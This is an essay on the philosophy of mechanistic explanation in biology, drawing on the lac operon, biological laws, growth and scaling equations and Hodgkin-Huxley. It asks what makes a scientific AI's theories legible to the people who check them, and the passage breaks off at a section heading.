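# Mechanistic explanation in biology as a form of legible output for a scientist AI

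## How biologists explain without laws of nature

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce a phenomenon, what each part does, and how the parts fit together. Many explanations in molecular biology, cell biology and neuroscience take this form. To explain how one nerve cell signals to the next, a biologist describes molecules that leave the first cell, diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second. This explanation includes no law of signalling and doesn't need an equation. Philosophers of science mostly neglected mechanistic explanations until the 1990s, when several of them (the "new mechanists") began to work out what these explanations must contain.

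The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a Scientist AI that would explain observations and estimate the probability of statements without pursuing goals. Its overseers would want to inspect its theories as well as its answers, and their ability to do so would depend on the form of the theories. A physicist can work through a short equation, but nobody has one for most of what happens in a living cell.

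### The covering-law account

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers modeled explanation on physics. Under the covering-law account, which Carl Hempel did the most to develop, we explain an event by deducing a description of it from one or more general laws and the conditions that held beforehand.

A block sliding down a slope shows the pattern. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of mg sin φ, where m is the block's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle of the slope. Friction resists with a force of μmg cos φ, where μ depends on the two surfaces. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the block accelerates at

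a = g sin φ − μg cos φ

Anyone who knows g, μ and φ can derive the acceleration, and on the covering-law account that derivation is the explanation. But even this example fits the account imperfectly, because the rule for friction is less dependable than people expect a law of nature to be. Jim Woodward (2002) uses the example in *What Is a Mechanism?* to point out that the rule is only approximate and that a little grease on the slope makes it inaccurate.

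Few biological generalizations look like laws, and philosophers disagree about whether any do. Machamer, Darden and Craver point out in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that Ohm's law describes some aspects of nerve signalling, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Such binding is a large part of how cells control their genes.

When biologists do have a dependable generalization, they tend to treat it as something to explain. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen give an example from respiration, in which cells use oxygen to harvest the energy in food and store it in a molecule called ATP. In the last phase, the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced does not exceed one to three. Even if someone called that a law and deduced particular cases from it, a biologist would still ask why the figure is three. Biologists answer that the main ATP-forming process occurs three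 times along the chain of reactions that ends in water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis". These counts are decent evidence of what biologists think they are looking for, though they can't settle what explains a phenomenon.

### What a mechanism is

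Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one, and much of the later literature starts from this definition. Entities are things such as a protein or a stretch of DNA, and activities are what those things do, such as binding or copying. "Regular" means that the mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part.

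In *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, Glennan (2025) defends a looser version, which he calls minimal mechanism. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". This definition no longer requires a start and a finish, or regularity, which many philosophers dropped to allow for mechanisms that work irregularly or only once. Glennan keeps the definition permissive because he wants to claim that most or all natural phenomena depend on mechanisms. The older definition is probably more useful for judging whether a proposed explanation is complete, because Machamer and colleagues supply a test with it. A complete description runs from start to finish without gaps, and an arrow marks a gap if nobody can name the activity it represents.

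The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists four elements that the common definitions share: a phenomenon, parts, the causal work the parts do, and organization.

### The lac operon

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, can live on several sugars but uses glucose first. To live on lactose, the sugar in milk, it needs special enzymes, which it makes in large amounts only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. The genes for these enzymes and the stretches of DNA that control them make up the lac operon. (An operon is a group of neighbouring genes under shared control.) François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed an explanation of how lactose switches these genes on, and other biologists later added the role of glucose.

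The operon contains three genes in a row, two of which matter here. One codes for β-galactosidase, the enzyme that splits lactose, and the other for permease, a protein that lets lactose into the cell. The promoter, just ahead of the genes, is where RNA polymerase attaches. This enzyme copies genes into RNA, which the cell uses to build proteins. The operator, a short stretch of DNA that serves as a binding site, is next to the promoter and partly overlaps it.

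When there is no lactose, a protein called the repressor, made from a separate gene, binds to the operator and blocks RNA polymerase from copying the three genes. The block is not complete, so the cell always has a few molecules of permease and β-galactosidase.

When lactose appears, those few molecules of permease let some of it into the cell, and the few of β-galactosidase convert part of it into a variant called allolactose. Allolactose, the inducer, binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor detaches from the operator. RNA polymerase then copies the genes, the cell builds more permease and β-galactosidase, and more lactose comes in. Once the cell has used up the lactose, the allolactose disappears too, and the repressor binds to the operator again.

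Glucose acts through a different protein, an activator called CAP. The promoter is weak, and RNA polymerase seldom attaches to it unless CAP is bound to the DNA beside it. CAP binds there only while it carries a small molecule, cyclic AMP, and the cell has less cyclic AMP when glucose is plentiful. So when both sugars are present, the repressor may be off the operator, but RNA polymerase still copies the genes slowly. Importing glucose also inhibits the permease, which leaves less lactose inside the cell to turn into allolactose.

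The phenomenon here is the pattern of enzyme production across the four sugar conditions, and it determines what belongs to the mechanism. The description leaves out the many other parts of the cell that do not affect that pattern. Explaining how β-galactosidase splits lactose would require a different mechanism, whose parts would be pieces of the enzyme and would not include the operator.

Philosophers have not agreed on how independent a mechanism's parts must be. Glennan once required that a scientist could in principle take a part out of the mechanism and study it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this requirement as perhaps too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. The repressor does meet it, because biochemists can purify it and watch it bind to DNA in a test tube.

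Most of the explanation comes from describing the activities. Machamer and colleagues adopt the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the word "cause" means little without a more specific verb, such as "push", "carry" or "burn". For example, that lactose causes enzyme production is a fact that needs explaining, and part of the explanation is that allolactose binds to the repressor, which then releases the operator.

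Organization covers where the parts are, the order in which they act, and how fast. A repressor bound to a distant stretch of DNA would not block these three genes. The cell's response to lactose therefore depends on how its parts are arranged, whereas its mass is the sum of their masses in any arrangement.

This account contains no equations, and Woodward thinks its generalizations are too local and too open to exceptions to count as laws. It still explains the operon's behavior, because a reader can trace how each combination of sugars leads to high or low enzyme output through named parts and what each one does. It doesn't specify how much enzyme is made, how soon, or at what concentration of lactose. Biologists who want those numbers write equations for the operon, but they need the list of parts and connections before they know which equations to write.

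### Interventions

Machamer and colleagues would say that "the repressor blocks copying" is a causal claim, and not just a report of a correlation, because blocking is an activity. Woodward argues that the operon makes some trouble for this answer. Allolactose brings about enzyme production by disabling something that was preventing it, a pattern that philosophers call double prevention. Energy doesn't pass from the allolactose to the enzymes in any obvious sense. Each step may be a recognizable activity, but the overall relation between allolactose and the enzymes doesn't look like one. Chaining the steps together isn't enough to show that the overall relation is causal, because A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C.

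Woodward bases his own account on interventions. An intervention on one variable is a change made from outside that can affect a second variable only through the first. In his example, a falling barometer reading predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both. Setting the needle high or low with a random number generator would be an intervention on the reading. It would not change whether storms occur, so the reading does not cause them. Lowering the air pressure would also change the reading, but it would not count as an intervention on the reading, because pressure affects storms independently of it.

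Adding lactose to a dish of bacteria is an intervention on lactose only if nothing else that affects the genes is added with it. Lactose that contained some glucose would not meet this condition, because glucose also affects the genes, through CAP.

For Woodward, a relation is causal if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the cause, a property he calls invariance. Invariance comes in degrees, and in an earlier paper he stresses that a generalization can be invariant even if it has exceptions and a narrow range (Woodward 2000). This makes the idea well suited to biology. For example, "lactose switches on the enzymes" is a causal truth about *E. coli* even though it fails in some mutants and largely fails when glucose is present.

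He adds a condition he calls modularity. It must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing the rules that the other parts follow. If a mutation destroys the repressor, RNA polymerase should still copy the three genes in its usual way, and the cell should make the enzymes with or without lactose. Mutants of this kind behave as predicted. If every change to the repressor had also changed how the three genes themselves worked, biologists would have had reason to think that they had divided the system in the wrong places.

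### Mechanisms, pathways and causal graphs

Biologists also explain by pathways, and the philosopher Lauren Ross (2018), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, argues that the new mechanists were wrong to treat "pathway" as another word for mechanism. On her analysis, a pathway is a sequence of causal steps that tracks the flow of something through a system. It leaves out most of the detail and shows *that* one step leads to the next, whereas a mechanism shows *how*. In one of her examples, the body turns cholesterol into pregnenolone, pregnenolone into progesterone, and progesterone into deoxycorticosterone. The order is fixed and no step can be skipped, but the pathway omits the enzymes that drive the steps. The pathway for lactose runs from lactose outside the cell, to lactose inside, to the two simpler sugars that it splits into. The repressor is not part of this pathway because the sugar does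 not flow through it.

New mechanists have tended to regard a pathway as an incomplete description of a mechanism. Ross replies by looking at what biologists themselves count as complete. She cites a biochemistry textbook that describes the whole pathway of glycolysis, the breakdown of glucose, as known since the 1930s. The same textbook says it is doubtful that anyone fully understands the mechanism of even a single enzyme.

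Glennan replies that detail and emphasis belong to descriptions, not to things. Protein synthesis is not more or less detailed than the circulation of the blood, though someone may describe either in more or less detail. A pathway, in the sense of a process that runs through a series of steps, is then one kind of mechanism. Psillos and Ioannidis, in *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, hold instead that a mechanism is nothing more than a causal pathway for some effect.

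We don't need to settle this dispute to judge a theory that an AI has written. Such a theory is a description, and Glennan grants that descriptions of pathways explain in their own way, so we can judge it by how much it explains to the reader. Glennan's example of a contact-tracing tree explains how a virus reached a particular patient, but not why one exposed person fell ill and another on the same path did not. A pathway is an ordered route of causal steps. Describing one gives less detail about how each step works than describing a mechanism does, and whether that is enough depends on the question.

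A causal graph drops something else. It consists of variables with arrows between them, and an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. Here is a rough one for the operon, where ⊣ stands for an arrow along which more of the first means less of the second:

lactose → allolactose ⊣ active repressor ⊣ enzyme production

glucose ⊣ cyclic AMP → active CAP → enzyme production

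The graph omits the permease, and with it the feedback that lets in more lactose. It includes the repressor again, because one thing can depend on another without anything flowing between them. But it leaves out the parts through which the repressor acts, so the same arrows would be correct if the repressor worked by destroying RNA copies after RNA polymerase had made them. A biologist with only the graph could work out whether enzyme production rises or falls when lactose rises, but she would have no reason to look for mutations in the operator that free the genes from the repressor, because the graph contains no operator.

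### Legibility

People explain by describing a mechanism, and the description can be wrong. The mechanism itself does not explain anything, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen remark; it was often at work long before anyone discovered it. An output is legible if a trained person can follow it, draw consequences from it and find errors in it.

The account of the operon is legible in this sense to anyone who has taken a term of genetics. They can follow it from sugar to enzyme and work out things not stated in it, such as that a cell with a broken permease will barely respond to lactose. The hardest part is ensuring that they can find errors. Suppose that, in a rival account, lactose attached directly to the genes and switched them on, with glucose acting as before. This account would give the right answer in all four sugar conditions, so testing its predictions in those conditions would not reveal the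 error. A reader could still notice that it gives the repressor no role, and that it implies a cell without a repressor needs lactose to make the enzymes, when mutants without a repressor make them without lactose.

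## Choosing between a mechanism and an equation

A biologist who wants to explain why *E. coli* makes β-galactosidase only when lactose is present will describe the repressor and the operator. If she then asks how much more slowly the bacteria grow when forced to make the enzyme all the time, that description doesn't help. She needs an equation, and *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression* (Scott et al., 2010) provides one. The form of a good answer depends on the question, even when both questions are about the same enzyme in the same cell.

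Philosophers came to this choice through an older argument about whether biology has laws. If it does, a lawlike equation might seem to be the right form for a biological theory, and a mechanism might seem to be only a stopgap.

### The case against biological laws

J. J. C. Smart argued in *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963) that biology has no laws of its own. One of his examples is the generalization that albino mice always breed true. If "mouse" means a member of a lineage on Earth, the statement refers to a particular place, which a law isn't supposed to do. If "mouse" means anything with certain properties, the statement also covers mouse-like animals on other planets, and we have no reason to expect it to hold for them. Smart compared biology to radio engineering, which applies physics to particular devices.

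Most later writers respond to Beatty (1995), who argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that every generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different. Laws are supposed to be true necessarily, not by accident. No sphere of uranium-235 is a hundred metres across, because that much uranium would explode. Probably no sphere of gold is that large either, but nothing we know about gold rules one out. Beatty thinks generalizations about the outcomes of evolution are like the one about gold, and so are not laws.

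One of his examples is the Krebs cycle, eight reactions that oxygen-using organisms rely on to get energy from food. As a matter of chemistry, these substances react this way when the right enzymes are present. But whether oxygen-using organisms have the cycle depends on whether they have genes for the enzymes, and evolution can remove genes as well as spread them. Some organisms already bypass two of the steps.

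Evolution can also produce different results under the same pressures, because mutations arise by chance and several designs may do the same job. According to Bergmann's rule, warm-blooded animals of the same species tend to be larger in colder climates, since a large body has less surface for its mass and loses heat more slowly. Thicker fur and burrowing also keep an animal warm, so the rule has many exceptions.

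A defender of laws could add conditions to the generalization until it covers only organisms with certain genes in certain environments. Beatty grants that such a statement might never fail. But it would come close to listing every chemical step from gene to trait, and he sees no reason to call that list biology.

Spherical viruses are a test of whether biology has laws of its own. Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug worked out in 1962 that their shells should contain 60T protein subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. T can be 1, 3, 4 or 7 but not 2, 5 or 6, so a shell can have 180 subunits but not 120. *Laws of biological design* (2010), a reply to Beatty, defends this as a distinctly biological law that holds even if spherical viruses need not have evolved. Beatty could answer that the rule belongs to geometry, not biology. The rule also has exceptions. In 1982 Caspar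 and other crystallographers found that the polyomavirus shell has 360 subunits, which would require T to be 6.

### Replies that weaken the idea of a law

Much of the debate concerns Mendel's rule of segregation, under which a sexual organism puts each of its two copies of a gene into half of its eggs or sperm. Some genes break the rule and get into more than half. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, agrees that the rule is a contingent product of evolution. But if certain past conditions caused the rule to hold, he argues, we should expect a further generalization that whenever those conditions occur, the rule will hold afterwards. The rule's contingency is no reason to think that this generalization is contingent too.

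Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, objects that Sober's version hides everything peculiar to biology inside the phrase "those conditions". The conditions in biology are numerous and unstable, and a small difference in them could lead to a very different outcome. She adds that physical laws depend on conditions too. Fourier's law of heat conduction presupposes that the universe has not reached a uniform temperature, but that condition has held since shortly after the Big Bang and will probably last. She would therefore grade generalizations by how stable their conditions are and how strongly the cause determines the effect. A generalization that scores well enough to guide our expectations can serve as a law.

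Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, also grades generalizations, but by their invariance, which he thinks is the kind of stability that explanation needs. The link between barometer readings and storms is stable under many changes in background conditions, but it isn't invariant. Invariance is the more useful standard for judging an equation that a scientist or an AI has fitted to data, because an equation can fit every observation closely and still fail when somebody changes one of its variables from outside.

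It also helps to separate claims about how a kind of biological entity behaves from claims about how widely such entities occur, a distinction Waters draws in *Causal regularities*. A biological generalization can combine the two. The claim that allolactose releases this repressor from its operator is about behaviour. Biologists once hoped that the operon model would explain gene regulation in all organisms. That claim about distribution turned out to be false, but this did not undermine the account of *E. coli*.

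Bert Leuridan argued in 2010 that mechanisms can't replace laws, in Mitchell's pragmatic sense of "law". He held that no mechanism can exist without regularities in what the whole does and in what its parts do, so an adequate model of a mechanism must include generalizations. But regularities might exist without mechanisms, and scientists can discover them without knowing any mechanism. A randomized drug trial, for example, can establish that a drug works without showing how it works.

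Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that mechanisms needn't be regular. The mechanism that releases a nerve cell's signalling molecules, for example, works about one time in ten. They also doubt that a trial is so free of causal knowledge. A survey of homelessness that picks street addresses at random will miss homeless people, and you have to know something about how the sampling works to notice the mistake.

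Craver and Kaiser's best argument concerns extrapolation from one organism to another. If we call a regularity in fruit flies "stable", we are only saying that it holds elsewhere too, which is what we wanted to find out. Knowing the mechanism gives us a way to investigate. They recommend Daniel Steel's method, which is to compare the two organisms at the stages where their mechanisms are most likely to differ. The fewer differences we find there, the safer the extrapolation.

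Part of Leuridan's case still holds. "Allolactose binds to the repressor" is a claim about allolactose molecules in general, and we couldn't predict anything from the operon account without it. Craver and Kaiser grant that biologists use such generalizations constantly, but deny that an explanation must be stated in terms of them. On their view, a model explains because it correctly represents the causes of the phenomenon, and a diagram, an equation, a text or a video can do that. If they're right, "mechanism or law?" is the wrong question, since an equation may itself describe a mechanism.

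Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, accept that mechanisms give rise to many of the regularities we rely on, but they think that explaining those regularities by mechanisms is still covering-law explanation. The arrangement of the parts gives them features they lack separately, and general principles govern those features. For example, a rod obeys the law of the lever only once it is mounted on a pivot. This view seems right when we know the principles and can derive the behavior from them. But biologists follow the steps of the operon without deriving them from anything.

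### Equations that answer "how much" and "how fast"

Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q that add up to 1. If Mendel's rule holds and mating is random, the next generation will contain the three possible combinations in these proportions:

AA: p²  Aa: 2pq  aa: q²

Under the Hardy-Weinberg law, genotype proportions stay the same in later generations unless selection, mutation, migration or chance changes them. Woodward thinks the law's derivation is explanatory because we can use it to work out what would have happened under different conditions. With different starting frequencies, the population would still reach stable proportions at once, but they would be different. Without Mendel's rule, one version of the gene would replace the other.

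Selection can then be added to the model. If aa individuals have a fitness lower than the others by a fraction s, the frequency of a changes in one generation by

Δq = −spq² / (1 − sq²)

Suppose a is lethal in double dose, so that s = 1, and makes up 1 percent of the copies in the population. According to the equation, that figure will take a hundred generations to fall to half a percent. The decline is slow because only one individual in 10,000 is aa and dies, while nearly 2 percent carry a single copy unharmed. A diagram of how chromosomes separate would not give us the hundred generations, and the calculation uses only the 50:50 split from that mechanism.

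Sober regards models like Hardy-Weinberg as laws that we can know by mathematics alone. Beatty replies that the Hardy-Weinberg law follows from Mendel's rule, which itself evolved. These positions are compatible. Mathematics guarantees that a population meeting the law's conditions will show the proportions it predicts, but biologists have to find out which populations meet those conditions.

The growth law of Scott and colleagues came from measurement. They grew *E. coli* in media of differing richness and measured the ratio of RNA to protein, r, which tracks how much of the cell consists of ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. At moderate to fast growth the points fell on a straight line:

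r = r₀ + λ/κₜ

Here λ is the growth rate, r₀ is the ratio at which the line meets zero growth, and κₜ reflects how fast the ribosomes work. Faster-growing cells need more ribosomes, and mutants with slow ribosomes need more still for the same growth rate. When Scott and colleagues instead slowed growth with an antibiotic that blocks ribosomes, the cells made extra ribosomes and the line ran the other way:

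r = r_max − λ/κₙ

The term r_max is the ratio that the cell approaches as the antibiotic brings growth to a halt, and κₙ reflects how well the medium feeds the cell. Setting the two expressions equal gives the growth rate:

λ = (r_max − r₀) × κₜκₙ / (κₜ + κₙ)

Scott and colleagues explain these lines by how the cell divides up its protein. Protein that goes into ribosomes can't also go into the enzymes that process nutrients, and a further share stays roughly fixed. Forcing the cell to make a useless protein should therefore slow its growth in proportion to the amount. They tested this with β-galactosidase and other proteins, and growth fell along a line that reaches zero when useless protein makes up about 48 percent of the total.

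The growth law does well by Woodward's standard, because Scott and colleagues changed the food, the antibiotic and the ribosomes separately and the relations held. The law doesn't explain how the cell senses its food supply and adjusts its number of ribosomes. Scott and colleagues presented it as usable before anyone has worked out the underlying circuits, much as engineers used Ohm's law before physicists understood conduction.

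Kleiber's law is a less secure case. Max Kleiber reported in the 1930s that an animal's metabolic rate R, the rate at which it uses energy, rises with its body mass M as

R = cM^(3/4)

where c is a constant for a given group of animals. West, Brown and Enquist derived the exponent in *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology* (1997). They assumed that blood vessels branch until they supply the whole body, that the smallest vessels are the same size in all species, and that evolution has minimized the energy spent on pumping. The volume of blood then grows as the 4/3 power of the number of capillaries. Since blood volume is proportional to body mass, the number of capillaries, and with it the supply of oxygen, grows as the 3/4 power of mass.

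Physiologists have disputed the metabolic scaling exponent for decades, though Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models*, treats it as settled. An older theory put it at 2/3 because animals lose heat through their surface. White and Seymour (2003) got about 2/3 from 619 species of mammal after correcting for body temperature and excluding animals not properly at rest. Savage and colleagues (2004) averaged the data within size classes, so that the many small species would not dominate, and got about 3/4. Kolokotrones and colleagues, in *Curvature in Metabolic Scaling* (2010), found that the exponent in mammals rises with body mass, so no single power fits the data. This would explain why samples dominated by small animals give values closer to 2/3.

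An elephant that weighs 100,000 times as much as a mouse should use about 5,600 times as much energy if the exponent is 3/4, but only about 2,150 times as much if it is 2/3. An elegant derivation can make a pattern look better established than it is. This one, at least in its simple form, gives a constant exponent, but the curvature suggests that mammals don't have one.

### Do the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explain?

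A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane that travels along the cell. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modeled it in 1952 using measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their main equation gives the current I through the membrane:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The remaining terms are currents carried by potassium, sodium and other ions that leak through. Each g is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily those ions can cross, and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which each current stops. The variables n, m and h run from 0 to 1 and change with voltage and time, which makes the conductances rise and fall. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from these equations that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured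 21.2.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what the variables n, m and h in their equations physically were. They pictured charged particles that move within the membrane and let ions through when enough of them are in place, four for potassium. But they warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture. They raised n to the fourth power because that fitted the delayed rise in potassium conductance, and said a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but wasn't worth the added complication. Biologists identified the ion channels, the proteins that let the ions through, only in later decades.

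Carl Craver, in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), concludes that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations described how the membrane's conductances change without explaining why. Marcel Weber, in *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008), holds that the equations did explain the nerve impulse, by applying physical laws about charge and current to the membrane. Arnon Levy, in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), argues that the equations explained the whole cell's behaviour as the sum of many small gating events, and that this didn't require knowing what the gates were.

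Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the question. The equations explain why the voltage overshoots zero: sodium rushes in and drives the voltage towards V_Na. This part of the model represents real ions crossing the membrane, and Hodgkin and Katz had supported it with an intervention in 1949, showing that the peak is lower when there is less sodium outside the cell. But the equations don't explain why the potassium conductance rises after a delay, because the factor n⁴ only restates the delay. That explanation came with the later discovery that the potassium channel has four subunits that each respond to voltage.

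David Kaplan and Craver (2011) made this lesson a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. A model is explanatory only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts.

They use the requirement against a model of finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in parallel, left and then right, find that above a certain speed the fingers slip into a mirror-image pattern. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model reproduces this with one equation:

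dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ measures how far one finger's cycle lags behind the other's, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The parallel pattern becomes unstable when b/a drops below 1/4. The model predicts the switch very well, but φ describes the movement itself, and a and b don't stand for anything in the nerves or muscles. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the phenomenon precisely but doesn't explain it.

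Defenders of such models reply that accurate prediction, including prediction of what would happen under other conditions, is all we should ask of an explanation. This seems too generous, because a barometer can predict a storm without explaining it. But the requirement may be too strict for some questions. The growth law's κₙ sums up the effect of hundreds of enzymes and corresponds to no single part, but the law still explains why useless protein slows growth. The requirement works well as a rule for reading an unfamiliar equation, because biologists can check by experiment the terms that stand for something in the cell, and the remaining terms show where the equation may only be fitting the data.

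### Explanations that leave the mechanism out

Some philosophers think that certain explanations succeed because they ignore mechanisms. Philippe Huneman (2010) argues that the shape of a network can explain what happens on it. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz gave the standard example in 1998. In a ring of a thousand people, each in contact with the ten nearest, a disease takes about 50 steps on average to get from one person to another. If everyone's contacts were random, it would take about three, and replacing just a small share of the local contacts with random ones brings the figure most of the way down to that. This holds for any disease that spreads through such contacts.

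Craver answers in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016) that a network explains a phenomenon only when its links stand for something that makes a difference to it. Neuroscientists can draw a network in which a link means that two brain regions tend to be active together. This network may have the same mathematical shape as a network of nerve fibres, but its links are correlations, which don't carry signals. The reply is good, but in making it Craver concedes that the shape does explain the speed once the links are real.

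Optimality explanations account for a trait by showing that it is the best available under certain constraints. The derivation of Kleiber's law is partly an optimality explanation, because it assumes that evolution has made blood vessels efficient. Explanations that appeal to a stable balance are similar. In a model that Godfrey-Smith describes, "hawks" fight over a resource until they win or are badly hurt, and "doves" bluff and then retreat. If the value of the resource is V and the harm from an injury is C, with C larger than V, the population settles with a fraction V/C of hawks, because each type does better when it is rare. Collin Rice argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2015) that such models can explain without tracing the causes that led to the outcome.

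A mechanist can accept that the hawk-dove model explains why hawks and doves coexist, but it doesn't explain what happens in an animal's brain when the animal retreats. The model also depends on causal assumptions that need checking, such as that offspring inherit their parents' way of fighting. Biologists disagree about how often evolution leaves organisms with inefficient designs, so the assumption that a design is efficient needs evidence in each case.

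Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They discuss a simulation in which identical particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide under a few simple rules. On a large scale the particles flow like a real fluid, although no real fluid consists of particles on a grid. Batterman and Rice say the model explains fluid flow because we can show that the details it gets wrong make no difference to the flow. Mark Povich (2018), defending the mechanists, replies that the model explains the flow through features it shares with real fluids, such as conservation of momentum. On either view, a long list of molecular parts would add nothing to the explanation.

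Godfrey-Smith suggests that we can tell in advance which systems call for a list of parts by asking what would happen if two parts changed places. Swapping a chromosome with a ribosome in a cell would usually be disastrous, and systems organized like this suit mechanistic explanation. In a gas, swapping two molecules changes nothing of interest, so averages are enough to explain its behavior. Populations of animals fall in between, though for many purposes they are closer to the gas. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks that calling natural selection a mechanism applies the word too broadly.

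### Nicholson's criticism

Nicholson (2012), in *The concept of mechanism in biology*, thinks that the new mechanists misdescribe mechanisms even in cells, where the concept should fit best. He distinguishes three meanings of the word: the doctrine that organisms are machines, the inner workings of a machine-like structure, and a step-by-step causal explanation of a phenomenon. Biologists today mostly use it in the last sense. Nicholson objects that philosophers treat these explanations as if they were machine parts working on their own inside the organism.

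A clock's parts exist before anyone assembles the clock, whereas the parts of a cell continually produce and repair one another. The repressor is available to bind the operator only because the rest of the cell keeps making it. A description of the operon assumes this ongoing production, and biologists choose where the description starts and ends partly for convenience. Nicholson concludes that a mechanism is a simplified model that biologists abstract from the organism to answer a particular question. Most mechanists would say instead that the model describes a mechanism that already exists in the organism.

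For a reader of explanations, the practical part of this criticism matters more than the metaphysics. Biologists chose the operon's boundaries, but that doesn't undermine the account, since allolactose binds to the repressor wherever they draw them. What they leave out can still matter. For example, the operon diagram doesn't show that making a great deal of β-galactosidase slows the whole cell, because the slowdown comes from limits on resources shared across the cell. How much of the surroundings to include is partly a general question about detail, but a written mechanism should at least state what it assumes.

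### Matching the form to the question

| Question | Form that answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system produce this behaviour? | Mechanism | Lactose switches on the operon's genes |
| How much or how fast will it change if we alter something? | Equation that holds under intervention | Growth law; selection against a harmful gene |
| Why do very different species follow the same numerical pattern? | Derivation from constraints they share | Kleiber's law, if the pattern is real |
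| Why does the outcome hardly depend on what the parts are? | Network or minimal model | Spread of disease; fluid flow |
| Why do organisms have this trait? | Optimality or evolutionary model | Hawks and doves |
| Will a result from one species hold in another? | Comparison of the two mechanisms where they are likeliest to differ | Heredity in fruit flies and other animals |

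## Writing a mechanism down so that it can be checked

Biologists often summarize a step in cell signalling as "MEK activates ERK". MEK and ERK are kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins, and they relay signals that make a cell grow or divide. Few cell biologists would dispute the sentence, but anyone who wanted to test it would first have to work out what it means. It doesn't specify whether MEK acts on ERK directly or through other proteins, whether the cell ends up with more ERK or with ERK that works faster, or in which cells this happens.

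Besides invariance and modularity, Woodward's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires any representation of a mechanism to let a reader see how the output would vary if an input or a part changed. "MEK activates ERK" barely meets this condition, because a reader can infer little more than that less MEK activity probably means less ERK activity.

### Sketches, schemas and filler words

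A mechanism schema, as Machamer and colleagues use the term, is an abbreviated description that biologists can fill in with known parts and activities. In the schema DNA → RNA → protein, for example, each arrow stands for a long process, and textbooks describe the steps. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. The two may look identical, so a reader has to ask for the missing steps to find out which one she has.

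In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver places descriptions on a continuum. At one end are models that give the right output for each input but reveal nothing about the parts. At the other is an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. He thinks few if any such descriptions exist, and that people couldn't use one because they can't keep track of so many interactions at once.

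Accuracy is separate from completeness, since a very detailed account may describe only a possible mechanism, and a sketch full of gaps may be correct as far as it goes. Craver calls an account "how-possibly" if it describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they exist. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A "how-actually" account describes the parts that do produce the phenomenon. "How-plausibly" accounts fall in between and fit the known constraints more or less well.

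The discovery of MEK shows why both distinctions matter. In 1991 biochemists knew that stimulated cells contained something that activated ERK, and that purified ERK could slowly attach phosphates to itself. So the activator might have been a kinase that phosphorylated ERK, or it might have made ERK phosphorylate itself faster. "The activator activates ERK" was true in both cases. By 1992 several groups had shown that the activator, now called MEK, phosphorylates a mutant ERK that has lost its own kinase activity, so faster self-phosphorylation could not be the whole explanation.

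"Activate" is one of what Craver calls filler terms, along with "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". These terms indicate that a part does something without specifying what. He doesn't object to a filler term if everyone knows it is a placeholder, or if biologists can replace it with a familiar activity when asked. It does harm when people forget it is provisional and believe they understand the step.

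"Modulates" is not on Craver's list, but it is vaguer than "activates". The claim "MEK modulates ERK" is correct whether ERK activity rises or falls when MEK becomes active, and it may even be correct if ERK only moves to another part of the cell. Only finding no effect at all would count against it. "MEK activates ERK" at least rules out a fall in ERK activity. "MEK attaches phosphates to ERK1 at threonine 202 and tyrosine 204" rules out much more, because a biochemist can mix the two purified proteins with ATP, the source of the phosphates, and look for phosphates at those two sites. A reader can test any verb in a proposed mechanism by asking which results it would exclude.

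### Lazebnik's radio

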